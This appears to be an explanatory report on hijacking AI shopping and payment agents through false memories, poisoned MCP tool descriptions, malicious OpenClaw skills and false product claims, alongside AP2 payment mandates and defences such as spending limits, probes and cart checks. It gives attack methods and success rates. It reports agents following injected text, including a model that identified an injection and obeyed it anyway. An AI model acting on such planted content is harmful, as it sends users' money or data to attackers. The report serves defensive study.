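Patlan and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, tested whether false memories could make AI agents redirect money. They studied ElizaOS, software for building agents that trade and send cryptocurrency. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million in total. Each agent had a single memory shared across all its users and platforms.

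On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent an agent a message containing a made-up conversation history and a harmless question. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to send ether, it sent the coins to the researchers' address. The payment took place on a test network, where coins have no real value.

The researchers then compared false memories with ordinary prompt injection on four models, using 135 cryptocurrency tasks, most of them multi-step. On the most advanced model, ordinary prompt injection almost never worked, but false memories succeeded in 55.1% of attempts. Telling the model to get the user's confirmation before any payment did not reliably stop the false-memory attacks. No software enforced that rule, so a false record of the user's approval could be enough to get around it.

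The 55.1% overstates the chance that a real attack would succeed from start to finish. The researchers put each false memory directly into the model's input, which assumes the agent had already saved and retrieved it. The models tested are also old.

### How often a false memory survives

Yang and colleagues measured those missing steps with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Their agent worked through ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. The researchers added poisoned text to only one tool result, in the first session. The table shows the results for five open-source memory systems.

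| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the content | Later tasks in which it recalled the content | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which the agent obeyed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

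Most of these systems stored the poisoned content almost every time, so they differed mainly in what they recalled. Graphiti, for example, kept full records but returned short facts that could omit the poisoned part. When a system did return the poisoned content, the agent obeyed it about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0.

An attacker could succeed more often by using another model to refine the text for each memory system. The agent then obeyed the text in 9% to 46% of later tasks, with the lowest rate on Graphiti and the highest on Letta.

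Loading about 50 harmless conversations into memory first gave some protection. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the agent then obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. The risk to someone who has used an assistant for months is probably closer to these figures than to those in the table. With Memora, though, the agent obeyed in 5.3% of tasks but at least once in 45% of runs, because a run had about 22 tasks on average.

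An agent's design also makes a large difference. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used 3,240 test cases to test two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same older model.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| False content reached memory | 34% | 67% |
| Once there, it affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the model's input at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it. Developers let agents save and recall freely because it helps with long tasks, and the safer design gives up some of that benefit.

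### Tool descriptions that users never read

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Whoever supplies a tool also writes its description, which the agent's software puts into the model's input. A malicious description can therefore change how the agent uses other, legitimate tools, even if the agent never runs the tool that the description belongs to.

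*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. The model that refused most often did so in under 3% of cases. In some attacks, the agent used the right tool but with a changed detail, such as the recipient of an email. A fraudster could try to change a delivery address in the same way.

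Wang and colleagues counted the model's requests but did not check whether the harmful action took place. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) actually ran the tools, testing 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software that connects models to tools. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests, but in most of these cases the researchers could confirm only that the agent had called the attacker's tool. They confirmed that secret data reached the attacker's server in 12.1% of the successes, or about 2.8% of all tests.

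The attack's success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 frameworks fell between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway, much as some of the sellers in Squire's test recognised the scam and still took the money. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, which rejected all of them.

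Websites can also offer tools directly to visiting agents. A real or fake shop could provide a checkout tool this way. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models with three newer ones in this setting. One misleading description succeeded an average of 74% of the time against the older models and still succeeded 59% of the time against the newer ones.

Shaikh and Montaruli mainly measured data theft rather than payments. But Mao and colleagues describe MCP as the main way financial agents trade, so a poisoned description could also affect what an agent does with a wallet.

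### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Criminals have made much more use of add-ons. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, lets users install add-ons called "skills", which are packages of written instructions that may include code. People share them on a public registry called ClawHub. The code can run with the user's permissions, so a malicious skill can often read any file the user can.

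In February 2026 the security company Koi Security exposed ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub. Another company, Antiy, traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The add-ons stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers imitated the names of popular add-ons and inflated download counts and ratings. They needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish an add-on.

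Estimates of the share of add-ons that are malicious range from under 0.2% to 36.8%. The highest, from *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026), describes ClawHub before it had automated scanning. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's estimate of over 800 malicious add-ons, or roughly 20% of ClawHub, which implies a registry of about 4,000. The 20% figure soon went out of date, because ClawHub had 33,399 add-ons by 20 March, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026).

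Studies also differ in how they confirm that an add-on is malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 malicious add-ons on ClawHub that researchers confirmed by hand, but the researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious add-ons from two other registries in a sealed environment. They confirmed that 157 out of 98,380 (0.16%) were malicious, and the registries removed all 157. This method gives few false alarms but misses add-ons that do nothing harmful during the test.

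A large number of malicious add-ons can come from very few criminals. One attacker had made more than half of the 157 that Liu and colleagues found. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious add-ons and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Most directed the agent to install malware disguised as a necessary program, and a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominated the collection. Attacks that relied only on misleading the model with words were nearly absent. Criminals have so far used add-ons mainly to deliver a kind of malware that already existed.

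*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which an add-on sent users' questions about their investments through the attacker's server. The attacker could read the questions and could in principle have changed the answers.

Configuration files, which set up an agent for a particular project, carry a similar risk. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes three ways an attacker could use a malicious settings file in a shared code project against a developer using Claude Code. One could steal the key to a whole team's workspace before the developer saw any warning. Check Point's own researchers found these methods and disclosed two flaws, both now patched.

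### What the remedies miss

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so that software can give less weight to notes from web pages or ignore them. In the office example, the record would show that the supplier preference came from an article. But it could fail to flag requests from the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft described, because a button's request to remember the company arrives as if the user had typed it. An agent can also lose track of a memory's origin when it summarises a long conversation and combines the user's words with text from a web page.

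An agent that obeys a false memory may save a record of what it did, creating a copy of the poisoned content that comes from the agent itself. In Yang and colleagues' first set of tests, such copies supplied at least part of the poisoned content in 18% to 40% of the tasks in which any was retrieved, depending on the memory system, so deleting the original note would not have been enough in those tasks.

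Expiry dates limit how long a false note can last. A 30-day limit would have removed the Larkfield note before the order on day 36, but it would also have removed the manager's real preferences unless someone renewed them. A limit would not prevent purchases made before the note expires, and a copy of the note might get a new expiry date. Yang and colleagues did not test expiry dates, but they found that poisoned content lost influence over time in four of the five memory systems. Much of the harm could therefore come before a long expiry date.

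Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This is free and should work for a note that praises an unfamiliar company. It is less likely to catch a plausible note, since the office manager might assume that a colleague had chosen Larkfield. Showing the note and its origin beside the basket would probably work better than listing it in a settings menu, because the manager would see it before buying.

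Prompt injection filters have trouble with stored content because a false fact doesn't have to contain an instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or patterns but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting three of them did not solve the problem.

Training the agent's own model worked much better in one experiment. Patlan and colleagues trained a small model on examples of false memories, and the share of 121 attacks that succeeded fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But the tasks had only one step, and the training examples were of the same general kind as the attacks, so the model might do worse against something new.

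A digital signature on an add-on or tool can show who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. This would help catch a supplier who rewrote a tool's description after the user approved it. Signatures alone would have done little against ClawHavoc, because the twelve accounts could have signed their own malware. ClawHub would also have had to verify publishers' identities. A signature on an add-on also doesn't cover programs that the add-on tells the agent to download, and most of the add-ons in Guo and colleagues' collection depended on such a download.

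Automated scanning also misses a lot. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious add-ons across seven registries, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 add-ons they had all checked. In a sample of 180, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the add-ons that two human reviewers flagged. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so the scanners may do better on outright malware.

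Attacks hidden in tool descriptions are also hard to detect. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks, along with 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

Other users provide little warning about malicious add-ons. In June 2026, 78% of the 65,175 add-ons on ClawHub had no stars or comments. Removing a malicious add-on may not keep it out for long, because attackers republish it under a new name.

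## Payment protocols and what their signatures leave open

Scanners miss many malicious add-ons and filters miss many false memories, so some agents that can pay will act on bad information. Payment protocols are shared technical rules that agents, shops and wallets use to arrange a payment. They can limit what a misled agent spends, and they leave a signed record of what its user approved. A valid signature shows that someone approved a cart and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the cart contains what the user wanted.

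### Stored cards, payment tokens and mandates

People can give an agent the power to pay in three main ways.

| Method | What the shop receives | What a dishonest shop could do | What it records about the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The card number, expiry date and security code | Take the payment, then charge the card again or sell the details | Nothing |
| Payment token | A stand-in number, which may work only at one shop, for one amount or once | Keep the money from that purchase | Usually just the approval of a payment |
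| Signed mandates | A signed record of the purchase, usually with a payment token | Keep the money from that purchase | The items, the total and any limits the user set |

Perplexity's browser used a stored card when it bought a watch from Guardio's fake Walmart shop. ChatGPT Wallet uses payment tokens. Mandates work alongside tokens, because a wallet can check the mandate before it issues the token.

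### How AP2 works

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open rules that any company can build into its own software. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

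An AP2 purchase involves the user, the shopping agent, the shop, a wallet that holds the user's payment methods, and a processor that takes the payment for the shop. It also needs a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the purchase and collects their approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids running this screen on a language model, so that a misled model can't change what the user sees.

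The first version of AP2 had three mandates, for the intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2 has two, a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Each can be "open", which sets limits for a future purchase, or "closed", which approves one particular purchase. The open mandates replace the intent mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the cart mandate.

Suppose someone asks for an electric kettle under $60 and stays to approve the purchase:

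1. **Intent.** The agent takes the request and searches for kettles. Nobody has to sign anything yet, because the user will see the final cart.
2. **Cart.** The shop lists the kettle, the price and the delivery details in a checkout and signs it. Software then computes a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone changed a single detail.
3. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, both containing this fingerprint.
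4. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user. When the user approves, their own key signs both mandates, or the company that provides the agent signs them on the user's behalf.
5. **Payment.** The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the fingerprint with the checkout it signed, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
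7. The shop and the processor return receipts.

If the user plans to be away, they approve open mandates in advance, with limits such as a maximum price or a list of permitted shops. These mandates include the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final cart and payment with its private key, and the shop and the wallet check both against the user's limits.

| What gets signed | Who signs it | What the signature proves | What it leaves open |
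|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for a later purchase | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | The user approved these limits for this agent | Whether the limits match what the user asked for |
| The shop's checkout | The shop | The shop offered these items at this price | Whether its description of them was true |
| The final cart | The user or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The signer approved exactly this cart | Why the agent chose these items |
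| The payment | The same signer as for the cart | The signer approved this payment for this cart | Whether the price was a good one |

The signatures also serve as evidence in a dispute. The first version of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red ones and a user who approves the cart without noticing. The main evidence would then be the user's signature on the cart with the blue shoes.

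### Other payment schemes

Several other companies have their own schemes, some of which work together with AP2.

- **Visa** launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).
- **Mastercard** wants agents to pay with a tokenised version of whichever card the customer chose, which keeps the customer's preferences and rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). It also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, a tamper-proof log of what a user authorised an agent to do. Such a log can help settle a dispute, but by then the money has gone.
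- **OpenAI** built its first checkout with the payment company Stripe. It also has a broad partnership with Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026).
- **x402**, started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is for buying things like data from other software. The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays and then repeats the request.
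- **The Machine Payments Protocol**, by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, works in a similar way. An agent can also set money aside for a session and sign small vouchers as it uses the service, which saves making a separate payment each time. Mao and colleagues judged this the most mature of the protocols they compared in early 2026.

Under x402, the agent pays before it receives anything, so a demand for advance payment is not a warning sign of fraud, as Srivastava and Paul (2026) point out in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. The payments they studied were also irreversible, whereas a buyer who pays by card has someone to complain to.

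According to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), shops will probably have to support several of these schemes because no single one is likely to become the standard.

### How a shop recognises a genuine agent

A shop that wants to admit customers' agents and keep out thieves' bots needs to know which company's agent it is dealing with and whether that agent has permission to spend. The simplest way to identify agents is for each shop or wallet to keep its own list of approved ones. This was the expected starting point for companies in AP2's first version. An agent can prove that it belongs on the list by signing its requests with a private key, much as a passkey does when someone logs in.

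AP2 addresses the second question with its mandates. For purchases made when the user isn't present, the open mandate names the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the private key. PYMNTS reported that Visa is using payment credentials to verify agents. The industry has not settled on one method, and the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its working group on agent authentication only in April.

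Recognising an agent doesn't show whether someone has misled it. For example, the hijacked browser in Zenity's Amazon demonstration was a genuine copy of ChatGPT Atlas.

### How a false stock claim passes every check

Suppose a shop sells two suitable kettles, one for $34 and one for $58. In its product description, the shop falsely claims that the $34 kettle has been discontinued and replaced by the $58 one. The agent relies on this claim and puts the $58 kettle in the cart.

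| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the shop sign this checkout? | Yes |
| Do both mandates contain the right fingerprint? | Yes, nobody has changed the cart |
| Did the user approve it? | Yes, they saw a kettle for $58 |
| Is the total within the user's limit? | Yes, the limit was $60 |
| Will the money go to the shop that made the offer? | Yes |

The user pays $24 more than necessary, although nobody has forged or altered anything. If the user had been away, the shop and the wallet would still have accepted the cart after checking it against the signed limits.

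Dishonest shops have long advertised a cheap product, such as a kettle, and then told customers that only a more expensive one was left. A customer in the shop can see the cheap kettle on the shelf, but someone approving an agent's cart may never learn that there was one. They would be more likely to notice the deception if the approval screen listed the rejected kettle and the agent's reason for rejecting it.

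### Attacks on AP2's sample agents

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) ran an early test of this weakness. They built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. An instruction planted in one product's description put that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 trials without it. In another 10 trials, a dishonest user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' data and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true success rate of this second attack could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The study used only one shopping task, so the planted instruction may not work as reliably for other products.

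*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger study, run on the sample software that Google publishes for developers. In all three of its attacks, a dishonest shop writes the text and the user is honest.

| Attack | What the shop's text does | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
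| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item or paying someone else | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim that leads the agent to a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

The 73.3% rate comes from the successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the documented default model, although the paper's summary presents all three rates as results on the models that AP2's sample agents use by default. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the false claim worked in 23.3% of scenarios. Upgrading to the newer model would therefore have made the claim about three times as likely to work.

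The 90% and 56% come from the researchers' best wording of the instructions, which they rewrote over three rounds. Vault Whisper rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper rose from 14% to 34% to 56%. A determined criminal could refine an attack in the same way, so the later figures are fair estimates of what one might achieve against this software.

The attacks also differ in harm. Vault Whisper revealed only a label for a payment method, such as the card brand and last four digits, which is not enough to make a payment. For Selection Whisper, the researchers scored the agent's recommendation, which a user could still have rejected.

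### Which models believed the claim

Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%. Paying for a stronger model didn't help much, since it worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.1% of the time. It worked on GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time and on Claude Opus 5 only 1.2% of the time, or one success in a little over 80 completed answers. Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked availability with the shop or suggested a third product. All three companies have since released newer models, and these rates may not apply to those models.

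Opus 5's result shows that a model can treat a claim about stock as something to check, which is often easy. If a rival seller has lied about whether the cheap kettle is in stock, the agent can ask the shop that sells it for a signed checkout. If that shop is itself lying, it can refuse to sell, and the agent's best option is to look elsewhere.

Training a model to distrust planted instructions doesn't seem to be enough, because a false claim contains no instruction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed planted instructions in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on false claims in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Across 27 models from six organisations, false claims about products worked 71.8% of the time.

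Louck and colleagues found the weakness not only in AP2's sample code but also in Google's consumer assistant, which millions of people can use without any payment protocol. They put two products on a web page and added one of four false or misleading claims in favour of the more expensive one. With its default model, the assistant recommended the more expensive product in 7, 11, 12 and 12 of 12 trials, depending on the claim, and never did so without a claim. When the researchers pasted the strongest claim straight into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. Google's protection evidently worked on text from the user but not on text from a web page, where a dishonest shop would put such a claim.

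These are small tests of a recommendation, and no money changed hands. Louck and colleagues also didn't test how often people would believe the same claims. Shops do discontinue products, and a person who reads that a kettle has been replaced will often believe it.

Google accepted the Vault Whisper report as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. When Louck and colleagues wrote their paper, the attack still worked on the current sample software. They had reported the false-claim attacks separately, and Google was still reviewing those.

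### A defence that blocks two of the attacks

Louck and colleagues also built a defence called A-VIP, which mostly ignores what the shop's text says and checks what the agent does.

The defense against Vault Whisper stops the agent from choosing whose payment methods to look up. The agent sends only the current session number, and the wallet identifies the customer from it. The request therefore contains no customer name that text on a product page could replace. The wallet returns a single-use token tied to that session, cart and shop.

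A-VIP counters Branded Whisper by saving a copy of the listing when the shop displays it. It rejects the cart if an item was not in the listing, a price has changed, the lines don't add up to the total or the money would go to a different seller. In the tests, these simple comparisons blocked both attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. However, they depend on the agent saving the listing honestly. Since AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, the copy should probably be made by ordinary software rather than by the model.

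The cart checks can't stop Selection Whisper. Louck and colleagues ran them on 68 carts that false claims had corrupted, and all 68 passed because each contained a real product at its listed price. A-VIP therefore requires the user's confirmation when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also flagged all 16 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was right and the user had not set a budget.

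A-VIP treats a budget set by the user as permission to buy without confirmation. Louck and colleagues write that this removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That can't be right for a more expensive product that still fits the budget. With a $60 limit, the $58 kettle would go through without a question. Elsewhere the paper describes sending purchases under a generous budget to the user for confirmation, which contradicts this rule. A better version might require confirmation whenever a much cheaper match exists, whatever the budget, although people who get too many such requests will stop reading them.

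The researchers also tried scanning the shop's text for suspicious wording. The scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a stress test. When other models could see its verdicts and try again, they got 79% of the cart-changing instructions past it.

### Other weaknesses in AP2

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines version 0.2 more broadly and lists 48 threats. Of these, 10 involve misleading an agent, 9 involve passing off an action as someone else's, and 13 involve compromised software, tools or directories. Another 9 exploit reused or mismatched purchase records, and 7 leave too little evidence to show who was responsible.

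They rated eight of the threats as high-risk, using the formula

score = 0.97 × (*C* + *A*) / 2

where *C* is a standard score for how serious a software flaw is and *A* is a score for how much an agent's autonomy, tools and unpredictability make it worse. Both run from 0 to 10, and a threat counts as high-risk from 7.0. Misleading an agent before anyone signs has a *C* of 8.3 and an *A* of 6.5, which gives 7.2.

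Half of the score depends on how much an agent is involved, so the formula ranks some serious thefts lower. Reusing an old mandate has a higher *C*, at 8.9, but scores only 6.3 to 6.7 because it depends less on what a model does. The eight high-risk threats are therefore the ones most specific to agents, and the other 40 may still be serious for a company that uses AP2.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight attacks on a system they built, because they could not find a complete public deployment of AP2. Nobody has measured how often these attacks succeed against a working AP2 service.

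*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 flaws unrelated to the AI model in three systems for agent payments, 14 of them in AP2's sample software. Three of the 14 are gaps in AP2's specification, so a company could follow the rules exactly and still have them. One of these is that the software trusts whatever email address it receives, which appears to be the weakness Vault Whisper exploited. Of the other 11, eight are in both the Python and Go versions of the sample code, and three are only in the Python version.

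One of these flaws could let someone spend the same payment token twice. The software checks whether a token is unused, then marks it as used. If two requests arrive almost together, both can pass the check before the software marks the token. When Louck tested this kind of flaw with two copies of the program running, double spending happened in 30% to 57% of trials, and in every trial when the requests were timed exactly. It never happened with a single copy.

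Louck says such attacks succeed 100% of the time whatever the model, but for flaws like this one, this is true only when the timing is ideal for the attacker. He demonstrated only one of the AP2 flaws on running software and showed the other 13 by analysing the code. A programmer can fix double spending permanently by making the check and the mark a single step, whereas no one knows how to make a model immune to false claims. Louck's defence, a program that sits between agents and payment services, blocked four of the five types of flaw in tests of attacks that passed through it. It could only warn about the fifth, passwords and keys exposed in places like logs.

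### When an honest-looking seller charges too much

Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, built a benchmark for determining whether a seller took money it should not have, whether or not anyone attacked the agent. It covers 20 types of fraud in simulated traffic based on 1,068 real payments. In six of these types, the seller is who it claims to be, and no identity check or signature could reveal the fraud.

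The detector was set to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, and it flagged 6.5% in the test. At that setting it did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types, including four of the six with a genuine seller. It caught only about 1 in 36 sellers who charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted. In the simulation, about 15% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote, so a stricter detector would have blocked many of them.

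One of the undetected types is impossible to catch by design, because the seller charges for a premium service but delivers a cheaper one, and none of the available data shows the difference. Each type had only about 30 test cases, so small differences between types mean little. The real payments came from six agents, one of which made 82% of the payments, and other agents may buy different things.

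Human review is too expensive for payments this small. The median payment was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul estimate that a review costs about $1, or 143 times as much. Reviewing just one payment in 143 would double the total cost of the agent's purchases. A cap on the agent's total spending costs nothing per payment and limits losses from both overcharging and hijacking, though the user still has to choose a sensible cap.

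### How far spending limits contain the damage

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and requires developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore tries to limit the damage. If an agent picks a bad product, the shop and the wallet still check the purchase against the user's signed limits, so the loss should stay within them. The success rates in Louck and colleagues' study don't contradict AP2's security claims, but they show how much the user's protection depends on those limits.

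Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for supervised purchases leaves limits out of both mandates, and that AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. This is consistent with the design, in which the user's approval of the final cart replaces limits. But the user is then the only safeguard against a bad choice, and hasn't seen the pages that led to it. Developers often start from sample code, so real products could easily have the same gap.

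The sample agent that buys without the user does set limits. Louck and colleagues took carts that false claims had corrupted in their tests and checked them against a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount.

| What the false claim achieved | Cases | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to someone else | 634 | The list of payees blocked all of them |
| Raised the price above the listed one | 534 | A maximum equal to the listed price blocked all of them |
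| Led the agent to a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum blocked all of them, but a generous one did not |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | Neither limit blocked any |

AP2 works well here against the most damaging outcome, a payment to a stranger. The added items are the least worrying, since the total stayed the same. The harm from the more expensive product depends on how low the user sets the spending limit. With a limit of $60 on a $34 kettle, the user could overpay by $26 at an honest shop, or lose the whole $60 if the agent can buy from a fake one. A limit of $35 would nearly remove the risk of overpaying, but the user would need to know what kettles cost before the agent starts shopping.

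An attacker can also try to change the limits before the user signs them. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The shop's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies this into the mandate as an $80 maximum with no restriction on who gets paid. A second agent should have flagged this, but a careless update to its instructions has made it accept such explanations. The user sees the $80 maximum, assumes it is a formality and approves it. The shop then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

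This attack is harder to carry out than a false stock claim because it needs a weakened second agent and an inattentive user. It is also easier to prevent. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen reject any maximum above the one the user stated, and reject a missing payee restriction unless the user explicitly accepted it. Ordinary software can compare $80 with $50, and text on a product page can't change the result.

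## Making purchasing agents harder to hijack

Payment protocols limit what a hijacked agent can spend. Developers also try to prevent hijacking, or to catch it before the agent does harm. They can train the model, screen the text it reads, restrict its actions or ask the user to confirm them. None of these works every time, so most products combine several. Google says its Chrome browser's protections mix fixed rules with models' judgements to make attacks "difficult and costly" rather than impossible.

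### Training models to ignore planted commands

Developers train a model on many web pages, emails and tool results that contain commands, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. People can't write enough varied examples, so some companies train another model to produce attacks. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's attacking model drafts an attack, runs it in a simulator that predicts how the browser agent would react, and refines it before the final attempt. In December 2025 OpenAI gave its Atlas browser a model trained to resist such attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

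Some of the best recent figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Gray Swan took attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked on many models. They cover 37 scenarios, and their aims include unintended payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts:

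| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and it tested Claude without Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection. All the scores may make the models look somewhat safer than they are. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because models do worse against attacks tailored to them. A new model therefore has an advantage because nobody has yet written attacks for it.

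Hijacking rates also vary with the type of agent. Fable 5.1's rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% when it controlled a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. An agent that clicks through a shop's website may well be easier to hijack than one that receives the same product details through a tool.

OpenAI's own tests gave higher rates for its GPT-5.6 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Between 2.94% and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For the version called Sol, the rate was 3.77%, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly by a user. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks, so their figures can't be used to judge which company's models are safer.

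Training can also leave unexpected gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But it was worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste in, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). A shopper might paste in a seller's message or a product description, and the model has a reason to trust that text because it arrives as part of the user's message.

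Training is the least inconvenient defence for the user because it adds no delay to a purchase, but it does little against false claims about stock.

### Screening text before the model acts on it

Software can mark or inspect outside text before the model uses it. Microsoft does both, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Its spotlighting technique sets untrusted text apart from the user's request, and its Prompt Shields product looks for attacks. Anthropic uses "probes", which examine each web page or tool result and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

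The table shows how much these safeguards helped Fable 5.1. The last two columns are for auto mode in the browser test and for probes alone in the other tests.

| Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
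| Writing code, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Probes cut the attack success rate by nearly four fifths in both coding tests. But the stronger attacker, which had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, still succeeded at least once in 36 of them. These tests were deliberately harsh, because Gray Swan had trained the attacking program on the same scenarios. A fraudster usually can't practise on the victim's setup, and repeated failures might expose the attack. Still, a filter that stops most attempts may not stop a persistent attacker.

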